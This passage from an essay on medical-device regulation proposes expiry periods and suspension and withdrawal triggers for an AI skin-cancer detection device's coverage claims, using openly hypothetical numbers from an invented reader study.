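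All of deVadoss's numbers are synthetic. They show how the rules behave under his assumptions, but the rules have not been tested on a real product or by a regulator. A sealed random sample also gives no protection if the company controls whoever decides which outcomes count as failures. deVadoss concludes that this adjudicator must be independent, but he offers no mechanism to ensure it. For a diagnostic device, a regulator could have an outside laboratory reread a random share of the biopsies.

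### Setting the triggers

The expiry date should depend on how much harm an unnoticed decline could do:

longest period without a new test = tolerable extra omissions / (cancers seen per year × plausible rise in the omission rate).

Suppose the clinics using the example device photograph 2,000 cancers a year, and the omission rate for cancers could plausibly rise by five percentage points. That rise would cause 100 extra omissions a year, or 300 over the three-year period on the disclosure sheet. If the regulator would tolerate no more than 100, the claim should expire after one year. The manufacturer could earn a longer period by showing that its monitoring would detect such a rise sooner.

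Letting a claim expire is much less drastic than withdrawing the product. In result A of the invented reader study, doctors sent 42 of 50 cancers for biopsy without the device and 46 with it. At clinics that see 2,000 cancers a year, withdrawing the device would leave 160 more cancers without a biopsy each year. If the device deteriorated until doctors using it found only 44 of 50, they would still find 80 more a year than without it. The manufacturer should then remove the coverage claim and warn users, but patients may be better off if the device stays. If doctors using it found only 40 of 50, they would miss 80 more a year than without it, and the clinics should stop using it. The comparison must also include unnecessary biopsies.

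For the example device, I would set these triggers:

| Event | What happens to the claim | What happens to the device |
|---|---|---|
| The expiry date passes without a new test | It lapses | Clinics may keep using it for a fixed period, with a notice that its coverage is unconfirmed |
| The model, threshold or camera changes | It lapses for the new version until that version passes the planned test | Clinics keep the tested version |
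| At least 14 omissions in a planned sample of 169 patients | The manufacturer suspends it | The manufacturer warns users, finds the cause and recalibrates on new cases |
| The recalibrated device names a cancer for more than 60% of benign lesions | It stays suspended | The manufacturer improves the model, because a new threshold is not enough |
| The evidence indicates that patients do worse with the device than without it | The manufacturer withdraws it | Clinics return to a safe earlier version or stop using it |

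The cases used for recalibration can't also be used in the new test. Five yearly tests need the same correction as five measures reported together, so each test would require 90 cancers with none missed, instead of 59.

The last trigger needs the most judgment, because proof that a device harms patients may take years to collect. The regulator shouldn't wait for that proof when the device may be missing cancers. When a monitor signals a rise in missed cancers, clinics should have a second doctor examine every patient whose list names no cancer until the manufacturer has explained the alarm. The manufacturer should agree to all these triggers before approval, because once it is earning money from the product, it has a reason to dismiss each alarm as chance.
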